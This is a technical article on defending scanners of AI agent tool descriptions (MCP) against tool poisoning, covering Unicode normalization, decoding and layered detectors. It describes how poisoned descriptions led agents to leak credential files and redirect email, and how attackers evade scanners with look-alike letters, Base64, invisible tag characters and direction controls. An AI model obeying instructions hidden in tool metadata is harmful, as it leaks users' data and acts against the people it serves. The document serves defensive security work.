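# Normalizing, decoding and combining detectors to harden scanners of AI agent tool descriptions

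## Tool descriptions, poisoned metadata and the scanners that check them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and acts through tools, such as functions that search a database, send an email or read a file. The model picks a tool by reading a short description written by the tool's author. The author can put instructions to the model in that description, and the model may follow them. Security companies and researchers therefore build scanners, programs that read tool descriptions before the agent does and flag suspicious ones. Scanners miss many attacks, partly because an attacker can write the same instruction in odd characters, in an encoding or in another language. To catch more of them, engineers mainly convert the text to a plain form before scanning it and run several kinds of detector instead of one.

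### How a description reaches the model

Most work on these scanners concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 so that AI applications could connect to outside tools without custom code for each one. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol's three parts. The host is the application a person uses, such as the coding assistant Cursor. Inside the host, a client keeps a connection to one server. The server is a separate program, often written by a stranger, that offers the tools. Zhao and colleagues report more than 16,000 public servers by August 2025, most of them from community developers and few of them vetted. In July 2026 the MCP project reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

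Under the current specification, dated 28 July 2026, a client finds out which tools a server offers by sending it a `tools/list` request (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The server returns a manifest, which is a list with one entry per tool, split into pages if it is long. The response also sets a time limit for keeping a copy, which is five minutes in the specification's example. The client then places the entries in the model's context, the text the model reads before it produces anything, so a description reaches the model whether or not anyone calls the tool. The security company Snyk points out in *How to Detect Tool Poisoning in MCP Server Security* (2025) that this text comes before the user's own prompts.

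Here is a harmless entry in the shape the specification prescribes. The comments mark every field that carries text of the author's choosing.

```jsonc
{
  "name": "get_tide_times",                     // TEXT: identifier
  "title": "Tide Times",                        // TEXT: label for people
  "description": "Lists tides at one harbour.", // TEXT: free prose
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
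    "properties": {
      "harbour": {                              // TEXT: parameter name
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Harbour, in English",   // TEXT: free prose
        "default": "Dover"                      // TEXT: default value
      }
    }
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "high_tide": {                            // TEXT: result name
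        "type": "string",
        "description": "Local time"             // TEXT: free prose
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The input schema lists the arguments the tool accepts, and the optional output schema describes what the tool returns. The specification recommends that the name be 1 to 128 characters long and use only unaccented Latin letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots, but it makes no such recommendation for the title or description. The protocol does not validate the description at all, as Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to the protocol. The model also receives the descriptions nested inside the input schema.

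The July release also gave tool entries more room for text. According to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), both schemas may now use any keyword of JSON Schema 2020-12, the standard vocabulary for describing data. These include keywords for titles, comments, examples and lists of permitted values, each of which can hold a sentence. An entry may also include icons, which are image addresses, and annotations, which describe the tool's behaviour. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server.

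### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning means placing instructions to the agent in a tool's metadata (its name, description and input schema). The security company Invariant Labs named the attack and published the first public description of it on 1 April 2025, in *MCP Security Notification* by Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer. Their definition also requires that the instructions be "invisible to users but visible to AI models". The model receives the full description, while the application usually shows the user a shortened one.

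Beurer-Kellner and Fischer tried the attack on Cursor. They wrote a tool that adds two numbers and put instructions in its description to read private credential files and pass their contents in an extra parameter, which the agent did. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its simplified dialog did not show the stolen key. The specification recommends having a human in the loop who can refuse a tool call, but here the dialog gave the user no reason to refuse.

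In their second test, they connected a trusted server that sends email and a malicious one with another adding tool, whose description contained false rules about the email tool. The agent then sent every message to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack only required the poisoned tool to be in the context, and the agent did not have to call it.

Invariant Labs also warned of what it calls a rug pull, in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. It recommends pinning each description with a checksum to detect any change. A checksum can't detect a description that was poisoned from the start, so in that case a person or program has to judge the text.

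Definitions of tool poisoning vary slightly. Cisco, the networking company, also counts instructions hidden in a tool's implementation code, which a scanner that reads only the manifest cannot find.

### Three kinds of detector

A rule detector searches text for a list of words or patterns and returns the name of each rule that matched, so the user can see why it fired. Many scanners write their rules in YARA, a pattern language that malware analysts use to describe suspicious files. The detector runs on the user's own machine and takes almost no compute per description. However, it can flag harmless text and miss harmful text. One warning in Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*, the guide to its scanner MCP-Scan, fires on words such as "Ignore", "crucial" and "important". It would flag a tide tool with the line "Important: times are local" but miss an order to the agent that avoided all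 the listed words.

A classifier is a model that developers train on texts they have labelled malicious or benign, until its scores separate the two groups. It takes in text as tokens (words and fragments of words) and returns a score, such as 0.93, and the operator chooses the threshold above which to raise an alarm. Most of the effort goes into gathering good labelled examples; after that, each description takes one pass through a fairly small model. A classifier can catch wording that no rule author wrote down if it resembles something in the training data, but it gives no reason for its score.

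A model judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether a piece of text is malicious. It reads the tool description as part of its prompt and returns a verdict, usually with a category and an explanation. It needs no training set, but each description requires a model call, which costs money and adds seconds of delay. Unless the operator runs the model locally, the text also goes to an outside company. The judge has to read any instructions an attacker has put in the description, so those instructions could influence its verdict.

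Judges raise their own kind of false alarm. *VIPER-MCP*, a 2026 study of vulnerable servers, compared its method with Cisco's scanner and traced that scanner's false alarms to its judge. According to the study, the judge works from tool descriptions without the code, so it flags tools with legitimately broad powers, such as those over files, as unsafe.

### Scanners in use in 2026

Cisco's open-source *MCP Scanner* (version 4.6.0) checks MCP servers with three engines that can run together or alone, according to its README. The first uses YARA rules and needs no account. The second uses a language model as a judge and needs a key from a model provider, though a local model also works. Cisco lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet as models it has tested. The third sends the text to Cisco's commercial AI Defense service and needs a Cisco key. Cisco does not state in the README whether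 that service uses rules, a trained classifier or a model judge.

Each engine returns a severity, threat names and a count of findings, and the scanner combines these results to mark the tool safe or unsafe. In Cisco's sample output for a tool that executes system commands, the rules and the judge each report two findings and the commercial service reports one, all high severity.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports that the rules in version 4.8.1 come in ten sets, on subjects such as tool poisoning, credential harvesting and data exfiltration, and run over descriptions and input schemas. Cisco's documented format for offline scanning similarly includes the name, description and input schema. It omits titles and output schemas, both of which carry text in the tide example.

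Cisco's "Prompt Defense" analyzer, one of its default checks, searches tool descriptions and system prompts for defensive wording against twelve attack types and reports where that wording is missing. The types include "Unicode/Homoglyph Attack" (homoglyphs are characters that look alike) and "Multilingual Bypass", but the analyzer does not turn look-alike letters back into ordinary ones. Cisco's README does not document any step that cleans, decodes or translates the text before the engines read it, though the code could contain an undocumented one.

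Snyk's Agent Scan is the successor to MCP-Scan, the Invariant Labs tool. The old package now installs the new one, snyk-agent-scan, according to Rubinlake's *Agent Scan*. According to Snyk's README, *Agent Scan*, the program finds the agents on a machine, connects to their servers, collects the tool descriptions, and checks them both locally and through a Snyk service that receives the tool names and descriptions. Users need a Snyk token. To get descriptions from a server that runs on the user's machine, Agent Scan has to start that server, which means running a command someone else wrote. It asks for consent first, and Snyk recommends using a sandbox for anything untrusted.

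Snyk does not specify in the README which kinds of detector run on its side. The older Invariant Labs guide gives some idea of the results to expect. It has separate codes for prompt injection in a description, descriptions that refer to another server's tool, and descriptions that interfere with the agent's course of action, plus warnings for suspicious words and changed descriptions. As with Cisco, the README describes no cleaning or decoding step.

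Other scanners exist, many of them small. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) surveys thirteen MCP defences and classes five as working before a tool runs: MCP-Scan, Cisco's scanner, the hosted service MCPScan.ai, the command-line program MCP-Shield, which relies on a language model, and the research system MCP-Guard. MCP-Guard is the clearest example of all three kinds of detector in one chain. Patterns first block the obvious attacks, a classifier fine-tuned from the text model E5 then looks for subtler ones, and a language model decides the cases that are still uncertain.

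The many available scanners still offer limited protection. Shen and colleagues compared five tools, including MCP-Scan, with their own catalogue of 38 threats to the protocol and found that together the tools covered at most 18. Zhao and colleagues ran scanners on malicious servers they had generated and judged the scanners insufficient.

### Recall and false-positive rate

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of malicious items that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags. With TP for malicious items flagged, FN for malicious items missed, FP for benign items flagged and TN for benign items passed:

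recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Suppose a test set contains 20 poisoned descriptions and 180 harmless ones, and a scanner flags 15 of the poisoned ones and 9 of the harmless ones. Its recall is 15/20, or 75%, and its false-positive rate is 9/180, or 5%.

A 5% false alarm rate is a bigger problem in a real registry than in a test set, because poisoned tools are presumably much rarer there. If the same scanner reads 10,000 descriptions, 20 of them poisoned, it still finds 15 of those but also flags about 499 harmless tools. Only about 3% of its alarms are genuine, and a person who has to check them all will probably stop checking.

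Recall and the false-positive rate mean little on their own. A scanner that flags everything has perfect recall, and a set of YARA rules came close to that in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a study of agent skills, which are instruction files that agents load for particular tasks. The rules had a recall of 0.91 and a false-positive rate of 0.82. A scanner that flags items at random has roughly equal recall and false-positive rates. In the kernel-evidence study, Cisco's rules without the judge had a recall of 15.9% and a false-positive rate of 16.3%, although some of the tampering was in server code that no manifest scanner could have read.

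### One instruction in many written forms

A rule that searches for "important" looks for those nine characters in a row. Someone writing a tool description can evade it by using full-width letters, as in ｉｍｐｏｒｔａｎｔ, or by replacing the Latin a with the Cyrillic а, which looks the same on most screens but is a different character to a program. An invisible character between two letters also breaks the match without changing what appears on screen. The text can also be encoded, for example in Base64, translated into another language, or reworded. Capable language models can often recover the meaning from these forms, but the rule matches only the forms its author anticipated.

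Classifiers and judges tolerate more variation than fixed lists, but a classifier trained on English sentences has little basis for scoring a block of encoded text. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026), a study of flaws in MCP software kits, found that most MCP security tools instead rely on predefined attack templates, which limits what they can catch.

Longer lists do not solve this, because there are too many variants. If each letter of "important" had only three look-alikes, the word would have 4⁹, or 262,144, spellings, even without invisible characters or other languages. A scanner can instead convert the text to one standard form before any detector reads it, a step called canonicalization, so that a single rule can cover all of those spellings.

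## Canonical text and the three readers of a tool description

A tool description has three readers: the person who approves the tool, the scanner that checks it and the model that acts on it. They process the same bytes differently, so an instruction can reach the model without the person seeing it or the scanner detecting it. Because the agent acts only on the model's reading, a scanner should check the text in the form the model will understand. Canonicalization is an attempt to produce that form.

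### Same bytes, different readings

The person sees whatever the application draws on screen, and fonts draw nothing for some valid characters. A rule detector compares character codes. The model receives tokens, and its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) accepts any valid character, whether or not a font can draw it. The harmless word "tide" shows the difference:

| How the author writes "tide" | Person at the approval screen | Rule that looks for "tide" | Model |
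|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | tide | match | tide |
| Full-width letters | tide, in wide letters | no match | usually tide |
| Base64 | a meaningless run of letters | no match | tide, if it decodes the run |
| Invisible characters only | nothing | no match | depends on the model and its tools |

Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, tested this gap with a real MCP client and a server whose tools used eight poisoning techniques. The defences were a simple keyword filter and a simulated approval screen. All eight texts were present in the form that a client passes to the model. Four got past the filter, and one of these was also missing from the approval screen because it was written in tag characters, a block of Unicode meant for labelling languages, which mainstream applications do not display. The filter applied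 NFKC, the Unicode normalization that replaces variants such as full-width letters, but NFKC leaves tag characters unchanged. Three Python server libraries gave identical results, so the gap probably lies in the protocol, which does not require the approval screen to match what the model receives.

Rashidi's test involved no language model, so it didn't show whether a model would act on the hidden text. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, asked five models trivia questions with a different answer hidden in invisible characters, and counted how often each model gave the hidden answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 0.8% of cases without tools and in 49.2% when it could run Python code, which let it decode the characters. Those averages include prompts that mentioned the hidden text or explained how to decode it. Without such hints, no model exceeded 1.1% without tools or about 11% with tools.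 An ordinary web page can't easily supply the hints, but whoever writes a tool description can, because the description goes into the prompt. The models also differed in which invisible characters they could read. With tools and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of messages in one kind and almost none in the other, which Claude Opus 4 followed every time.

Newer models have replaced all five, so the percentages are dated. The dependence on tools and context matters more for a scanner. The same description may be harmless to one agent and poisoned for another, and a scanner that checks a public registry cannot determine which agents will load it, so it has to be designed for a capable reader.

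### Older forms of the problem

MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Its entry *CWE-180*, which dates from 2006, covers programs that validate input before they canonicalize it. In its example, a program should only accept files inside the folder `/safe_dir/`, so it checks that the path starts with those characters. The path `/safe_dir/../` passes this check, but two dots mean "go up one folder", so when the file system resolves the path, the result lies outside the permitted folder. MITRE's remedy is to resolve the path first and then check the result.

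That case is easy to fix because the file system has a fixed rule for resolving paths and the program can call it. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) studied a harder case in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*. Network monitors search copies of the packets travelling to a computer for known attack strings. But computers differ in which faulty packets they accept, and a monitor can't determine from a packet alone whether its target will accept it. An attacker could add packets that the monitor accepted and the target dropped, breaking up the attack string in the monitor's copy while the target received it whole. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular monitors, and all were vulnerable to every class of attack.

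A scanner of tool descriptions is closer to the network monitor. Nobody can write down the model's rule for reading odd text, so the scanner can't apply that rule. It has to generate the readings a capable model might plausibly reach and check each one.

A scanner does have one advantage over the monitors if it sits between the server and the agent. It can hold a description back until it has finished checking it, and refuse it if something goes wrong. The monitors watched passively, so when one crashed, the traffic kept flowing unchecked, which Ptacek and Newsham call failing open.

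### What a canonical form is

To define canonicalization as a function c, one first has to decide which strings count as the same. Write x ~ y when x and y do. Then c should meet two conditions:

- c(x) ~ x, so cleaning does not change the content;
- if x ~ y, then c(x) = c(y), so all spellings end up identical.

Since c(x) and x are equivalent, the second condition gives c(c(x)) = c(x). The function c is therefore idempotent, meaning that cleaning a text twice has the same effect as cleaning it once. The standard Unicode normalizations are also idempotent, and according to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025), equivalent strings in normalized form have "a unique binary representation".

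Real cleaning functions sometimes lack the property, as Spotify discovered when a user showed that he could take over other people's accounts. Spotify converted each username to a canonical form so that "BigBird" and "bigbird" would count as one name. For a name in small raised capitals, the function returned "BIGBIRD" after one pass and "bigbird" after two. Account creation applied the function once and the password-reset link applied it again, so the new password went to the existing "bigbird" account. The function worked properly only on characters from an old version of Unicode, and a Python upgrade had removed the check that limited input to those characters. Spotify's emergency fix was to accept a new name X only if X = c(X).

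A scanner can fail in the same way if it cleans a description once and the client, or another gateway, cleans it again. The second cleaning may change the text, so the model would receive a version that the scanner never checked. The Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update UTS #39, Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2014) records a correction to its look-alike tables after someone reported a problem with idempotence, which shows that even official data can contain this fault.

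### Is Base64 text equivalent to its decoded text?

The string `VGlkZXM=` is Base64 for "Tides". A person reading it won't recognize the word, and a rule that searches for "Tides" won't match it. A model may decode it, depending on the model, its tools and the surrounding text. A model can also decode text without acting on it, so Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, tested commercial models and scored separately whether they recovered the disguised meaning and whether their output acted on it. In several settings, the configurations that recovered the meaning more often also acted on it more often.

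So "~" has no single answer here, and a safe scanner has to treat the decoded text as something the model may read. Every four-letter word is also valid Base64, so a program that replaced whatever it could decode would turn "tide" into three meaningless bytes and destroy the text it was supposed to check. The scanner should therefore keep the original alongside the decoded text, and check the decoded text as strictly as any other untrusted text. Schwarz makes the same recommendation for language-model systems in general.

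Scanners often decode the same input repeatedly, which doesn't conflict with MITRE's warning to programmers against decoding input twice. A web application decodes its input a fixed number of times, and a check must match that number. A model doesn't decode a fixed number of times, so the scanner checks the result after each layer.

### Cleaning can create a string or erase one

MITRE's *Collapse of Data into Unsafe Value* is a separate catalogue entry for filters that reduce harmless-looking data to a dangerous value. For example, a filter that deletes the word "tide" once from "titidede" leaves "tide". GCVE's *CWE 182*, a copy of that entry, lists real products that made this mistake, including a web filter that removed a script tag nested inside another script tag.

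Deleting single characters carries the same risk. A draft of the Unicode Consortium's report on Unicode security describes a gateway that blocks the word "delete" but passes "deXlete", where X stands for a character with no assigned meaning. If a later program silently drops the X, the forbidden word reappears behind the gateway. The Consortium recommends replacing such characters with a visible one instead of removing them. It has not maintained the report since 2014, and its *Stabilized Technical Report* notice warns that some of the advice may be out of date, but this mechanism has not changed. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes a more recent case, a Java function, often recommended online, that removes invisible tag characters in one pass. On some inputs, the leftover pieces join into a new tag character. AWS's version repeats the removal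 until the text stops changing.

Deletion works better than replacement for matching, because a rule that looks for "delete" won't match the word with a replacement character in the middle. But deleting characters after the check is dangerous, so the last text the detectors scan should be the text that goes to the model.

Cleaning can also remove the attack before any detector checks the text. *Advanced Topic of the Week*, from the security company LevelBlue, documents this for ModSecurity, a web application firewall. One of the firewall's cleaning steps deleted comments, which databases ignore. An attacker put the start of a comment in one field of a web request and a database command in the next. The firewall treated the whole request as one text, deleted everything after the comment mark and found no attack in what remained. The application handled the fields separately, so the command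 survived.

Tool descriptions have a simpler version of this problem. Once a cleaner strips the tag characters from Rashidi's hidden example, only "Formats code neatly." is left, and any detector will pass it. The tag characters were the best evidence available, because they have hardly any legitimate use in a description of a code formatter. A scanner should list every suspicious character before removing any, and count the list as a finding.

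### Which text to scan

If a scanner reads only the cleaned text, any mistake in the cleaning affects the scan. Scanning several views of the text covers for those mistakes but takes more processing. ModSecurity addressed the comment trick with an option that runs the rule after each cleaning step instead of only at the end, so the rule matched before the comment step deleted the command. LevelBlue notes that this adds delay and false alarms. The project that maintains ModSecurity's main rule set turned the option on only in a setting it named "paranoid mode".

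CASCADE, a defence built for MCP, uses the same idea from the start. Its developers, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), audited it in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. CASCADE's stand-alone rule engine normalizes the text, decodes seven common kinds of encoding, and then runs 93 patterns on four views: the original, the normalized text, a view with repeated characters compressed, and a lowercase view. On the study's own collection of 5,000 texts, this engine had a false-positive rate of 6.05%.

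If a scanner raises an alarm whenever a detector flags any view of a description, its false-positive rate is at least the highest rate on any single view and at most the sum of the rates. With four views at 1% each, it lies between 1% and 4%. For ordinary English descriptions it should stay near the bottom of that range, because cleaning hardly changes them and the views are nearly identical. Adding views cannot lower recall, since an alarm on one view stands whatever the others show. Scanning every distinct view is therefore the better default for rules and small classifiers. For a model judge, which charges for each call, an operator may prefer to send only the views that differ from the raw text by more than capitalization.

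### What to forward: raw text, cleaned text or nothing

A scanner that cleans a copy and forwards the raw text preserves everything the author wrote, including anything the cleaning failed to reveal. If it forwards the cleaned text instead, the model reads something much closer to what the scanner checked. *enclawed* (2026), a framework for hardening AI assistant gateways, forwards the cleaned text. It replaces control characters, deletes invisible ones, and then marks any line that imitates the start of a new speaker's turn. Because this check follows the deletions, it also catches imitations that the deletions create. The last step adds an invisible character to disarm certain formatting marks, so a later scanner would have to allow for that character to avoid a false alarm.

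Rewriting also damages some legitimate text. Graves points out that several Indian scripts and many emoji depend on zero-width joiners, which a crude filter deletes. AWS notes that stripping tag characters turns the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags. A lost flag hardly matters in a tool description, but a garbled Hindi sentence could lead the agent to call the wrong tool.

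Names need stricter treatment than prose. When the agent calls a tool, the client sends the tool's name and parameter names back to the server, which won't recognise them if a scanner has changed the spelling. Cleaning could also give two tools the same name. Spotify's emergency rule, which accepts a name only if it is already in canonical form, fits here. Honest authors would have little trouble following it, because the MCP specification already recommends plain Latin characters for tool names.

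The remaining option is to flag the entry and ask a person. CASCADE's full pipeline, which uses a different rule module from the stand-alone engine, can allow a request, block it or refer it for review. Without its model judge, the pipeline had a false-positive rate of 1.51% counting only blocked requests and 11.70% counting referrals too. Roughly one benign request in ten went to a person, which is too many to read carefully. Flagging works better for a few rare signals, such as hidden characters in an English description, but reviewers need a screen that marks those characters. Rashidi suggests a visible placeholder, like the one web browsers show for characters their fonts lack.

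On balance, a gateway that can edit the manifest should reject names that are not canonical, forward descriptions with only light character cleaning, and use the decoded, translated and look-alike views only for detection. Most scanners run outside the agent and can't edit the manifest, so the client will load the raw text. These scanners have to report any suspicious difference between the raw and cleaned forms.

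### What to hash

Rashidi recommends that clients store a hash of the metadata the user approved and ask for approval again when it changes, much as Invariant Labs does for rug pulls. Hashing cleaned text avoids asking again when only a space changes, but the hash has to cover exactly what the model receives. If the client hashes the cleaned text and sends the raw text to the model, a server could add an invisible message after approval without changing the hash, because the cleaner would delete the message before hashing.

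The manifest is JSON, which allows an entry's fields to appear in any order, so the client should put them in a fixed order before hashing and leave the text inside them unchanged. It should also store the version of its cleaning code, because an update to that code can change the cleaned text, and therefore the hash, even if the server has changed nothing.

### The order of the steps

The steps fit together roughly as follows, for a gateway that can edit what it forwards:

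```
clean(x):
    repeat up to 5 times:
        y = normalize(remove_invisible(x))
        if y == x: return x
        x = y
    fail                                   # the text never settled

check(entry):                              # one tool from the manifest
    for each text field in entry:
        raw = the field exactly as received
        findings += suspicious characters in raw
        if field is a name and clean(raw) != raw: return REJECT

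        views  = raw, clean(raw)
        views += clean(each passage decoded from those views)
        views += translation of each view that is not in English
        views += look-alikes mapped, lowercase copy of each view
        findings += run detectors on every distinct view

    findings += run detectors on all cleaned fields joined together
    decide from findings: REJECT, ASK A PERSON or PASS
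    on PASS: forward the cleaned entry and store its hash
    on any error or time-out: return REJECT
```

The program lists suspicious characters first because the next step removes them. It deletes invisible characters before normalizing because an invisible character between a letter and its accent stops normalization from joining the two. It decodes before translating because translation software may mishandle encoded passages. It maps look-alikes last because this step turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones, which would garble a genuine Russian sentence before translation.

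The detectors also run on the joined fields because the model reads the whole entry together, and an author can start a sentence in the description and finish it in a parameter. The Unicode Consortium warns that joining two normalized strings can give a different result from normalizing the joined string, so the program should clean the joined text again before scanning it.

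## Unicode NFKC normalization and invisible characters

Unicode gives every character a number called a code point, such as U+0074 for the letter t. Text cleaning usually starts with NFKC normalization, which replaces variant characters but does not delete invisible ones, so a scanner needs another step to handle those.

### Canonical and compatibility equivalence

The Unicode standard defines two ways that different code points can count as the same text. Canonically equivalent strings represent the same character and should always look and behave alike. For example, Ç can be one code point or a plain C followed by a combining cedilla, a mark that attaches to the letter before it. The ohm sign and the Greek capital omega are also canonically equivalent.

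Compatibility equivalence is looser than canonical equivalence. It links characters that represent the same abstract character but may look or behave differently, such as the superscript ³ and the digit 3, a circled 1 and a plain 1, or a no-break space and an ordinary space. The difference is often only styling, but sometimes it carries meaning, as in mathematics, where a blackletter H and an ordinary H can stand for different things.

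### The four normalization forms

The normalization algorithm has up to three steps:

1. Decompose each character into its parts, and split those parts again until nothing more can be split.
2. Sort the combining marks after each letter into a fixed order.
3. Join letters and marks back into single characters where a canonically equivalent one exists.

The four forms differ in which equivalences the first step uses and in whether the third step runs. The K stands for compatibility, because C already stands for composition. The last column shows each form's output for "ﬁancé" when the author types the first two letters as the single ligature character ﬁ.

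| Form | Decomposition | Joins afterwards | Result for "ﬁancé" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | canonical | no | ligature stays, é splits into e and an accent |
| NFC | canonical | yes | unchanged |
| NFKD | canonical and compatibility | no | f and i separate, é splits |
| NFKC | canonical and compatibility | yes | f and i separate, é stays whole |

NFKC never puts a ligature back together because its joining step uses only canonical pairs. NFC and NFD, by contrast, leave ligatures and full-width letters unchanged. Web standards recommend NFC for content, but a scanner that uses it gets almost no protection against disguised letters.

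### NFKC on harmless words

| Text | Code points before | Code points after NFKC | Reads as |
|---|---|---|---|
| ｔｉｄｅ | U+FF54 U+FF49 U+FF44 U+FF45 | U+0074 U+0069 U+0064 U+0065 | tide |
| oﬃce | U+006F U+FB03 U+0063 U+0065 | U+006F U+0066 U+0066 U+0069 U+0063 U+0065 | office |
| 2³ | U+0032 U+00B3 | U+0032 U+0033 | 23 |
| 2¼ | U+0032 U+00BC | U+0032 U+0031 U+2044 U+0034 | 21⁄4 |

In the first two rows, NFKC helps the scanner because a rule that looks for "tide" or "office" now matches. In the other two, it changes the meaning. NFKC turns 2³, which is eight, into 23, and 2¼ into 21⁄4, which reads as twenty-one quarters. If a gateway forwarded the NFKC text of a tool that accepts "up to 2³ files", the agent might send 23.

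The Unicode Consortium warns that the compatibility forms, NFKC and NFKD, "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". It compares them to converting text to lowercase, which helps a program identify the core meaning but also alters the text. This suggests using NFC for the copy a gateway forwards and NFKC for a copy that only the detectors read.

A gateway could also apply only some of the compatibility mappings. The Unicode Character Database tags each mapping with a type, such as "wide" for full-width letters, "super" for superscripts and "fraction" for fractions (Unicode Consortium, 2026). Skipping the "super" and "fraction" mappings would preserve 2³ and 2¼. The result would no longer be NFKC, so the developer would have to check that the function is still idempotent.

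NFKC adds very little processing time for plain English metadata. Like the other three normalization forms, it leaves ASCII text (unaccented letters, digits and basic punctuation) unchanged, so it can't cause a false alarm on such text. Unicode also publishes data that programs can use to quickly confirm that most strings are already normalized. Unusual text can grow, though, because the longest compatibility mapping turns one character into 18. A scanner that limits the length of a description should therefore check the limit again after normalizing.

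The result of normalization also depends on the program's version of the Unicode data. Any two versions since 4.1 give the same result if both define every character in the text. A program with older data leaves newer characters unchanged. According to the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* page, the version planned for September 2026 adds 13,047 characters. A scanner should report any character missing from its data as a finding, because a newer client might normalize it differently.

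### What NFKC leaves alone

A short Python test shows the limit. The word is "tide" with a zero-width space, U+200B, in the middle:

```python
import unicodedata

word = "ti\u200bde"
unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", word) == word   # True: nothing removed
```

Unicode has two overlapping groups for characters like this one. Format characters are a general category, abbreviated Cf, whose members mostly control layout, such as where a line may break. Default-ignorable characters are those for which a program should draw nothing unless it supports them. Many characters belong to both groups, but some belong to only one. NFKC changes none of the examples in this table:

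| Kind of character | Example | Legitimate use | Format character | Default-ignorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | U+200B | line breaks in Thai or Khmer | yes | yes |
| Joiner and non-joiner | U+200D, U+200C | Persian, Indic scripts, emoji | yes | yes |
| Direction controls | U+200E, U+202E | Arabic or Hebrew mixed with Latin text | yes | yes |
| Tag characters | U+E0067 | flags of England, Scotland and Wales | yes | yes |
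| Variation selectors | U+FE0F | choosing the colour version of an emoji | no | yes |
| Hangul fillers | U+1160 | incomplete Korean syllables | no | yes |
| Arabic year sign | U+0601 | marking a number as a year | yes | no |
| Annotation characters | U+FFF9 | attaching a note to a word | yes | no |

Variation selectors are combining marks that specify how the preceding character should be drawn, and they survive normalization by design. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the core standard, explains that some East Asian characters have two forms that normalization would merge, and that a selector preserves the difference.

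Unicode direction controls can make characters appear on screen in a different order from the one stored in memory. If an author stores "edit" after a control that forces right-to-left display, the person at the approval screen sees "tide", while the model receives the letters in their stored order. Removing the control from the scanner's copy lets the scanner check the same word the model reads, but the person has still approved a different one.

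NFKC also doesn't convert letters of other scripts to the Latin letters they resemble. The Cyrillic а has no compatibility mapping to the Latin a, so a scanner needs a separate mapping of look-alike characters to catch it. NFKC never changes private-use characters, whose meaning Unicode leaves to private agreement.

### NFKC and NFKC_Casefold

Unicode has another function, NFKC_Casefold, that does remove default-ignorable characters. The Unicode Consortium designed it for comparing identifiers, such as usernames, without regard to case. It applies the compatibility mappings, replaces capitals with a common lower-case form and deletes every default-ignorable character. The functions treat the word "Ｔide" as follows when the T is full-width and a zero-width space, shown here as a dot, follows the i:

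| Function | Result | Does a rule for "tide" match? |
|---|---|---|
| NFC | Ｔi·de | no |
| NFKC | Ti·de | no |
| NFKC_Casefold | tide | yes |

This makes NFKC_Casefold a good basis for a detection copy, but the scanner must convert the words in its rules in the same way or some will never match. For example, folding turns the German ß into ss, so a rule that contains ß would find nothing in the folded text. Folding also turns both "Maße" (dimensions) and "Masse" (mass) into "masse", which is another reason to keep this copy away from the agent.

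Deleting invisible characters can also merge words. A zero-width space marks a word boundary without showing a gap, and an author could use one in place of an ordinary space. Deleting it turns "high·tide" (where · marks the zero-width space) into "hightide", which a rule for the two separate words won't match. A scanner can handle zero-width spaces both within and between words by checking one copy with them deleted and another with them replaced by ordinary spaces.

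Some papers credit plain NFKC with removing characters that it leaves intact. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) is a benchmark of web pages with hidden instructions, aimed at systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It lists "Unicode normalization (e.g., NFKC) that removes zero-width characters and common homoglyph tricks" as a defence, but elsewhere describes the same defence as NFKC plus a step that strips control characters. With that defence on, instructions hidden with zero-width characters succeeded about a third as often, and the stripping step must account for the drop. A developer who copied only the NFKC call would leave those characters in place.

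Four poisoning techniques got past the NFKC-based keyword filter in Rashidi's July 2026 test. Three of them used ordinary visible letters, which even a complete character cleaner would leave unchanged.

### Removal by property and removal by list

Many home-made cleaners delete a short list of code points, typically the zero-width space, the two joiners and the byte order mark (U+FEFF, a signature at the start of some files). A short list is easy to read and test, but it misses any character its author forgot, and the table above lists many. A filter with those four entries passes tag characters, variation selectors and direction controls.

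A scanner can remove characters by their properties in the Unicode database, but the result depends on which property it uses. Deleting all format characters catches tags, joiners and direction controls but leaves variation selectors and Hangul fillers, because Unicode classes the selectors as marks and the fillers as letters. It would also delete the Arabic year sign, which is visible text. A passage of the standard quoted on Sourceware, a host for free software projects, warns that implementers often wrongly assume programs can ignore all format characters on display.

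The default-ignorable property fits the purpose better because it covers characters that a screen normally doesn't show. It also includes ranges of code points that Unicode has reserved for future characters of this kind, so a scanner that uses it can recognize some invisible characters before the Consortium defines them. A fixed list would need an update each time a new one is defined.

A character's properties can also change. Unicode originally classified the zero-width space as a space character, but the Consortium later reclassified it as a format character because it controls line breaking. A cleaner that looked for it by its old category would have missed it after the update. The Consortium advises programmers to use the published default-ignorable property instead of rebuilding it from other categories, because home-made versions tend to diverge from the official one.

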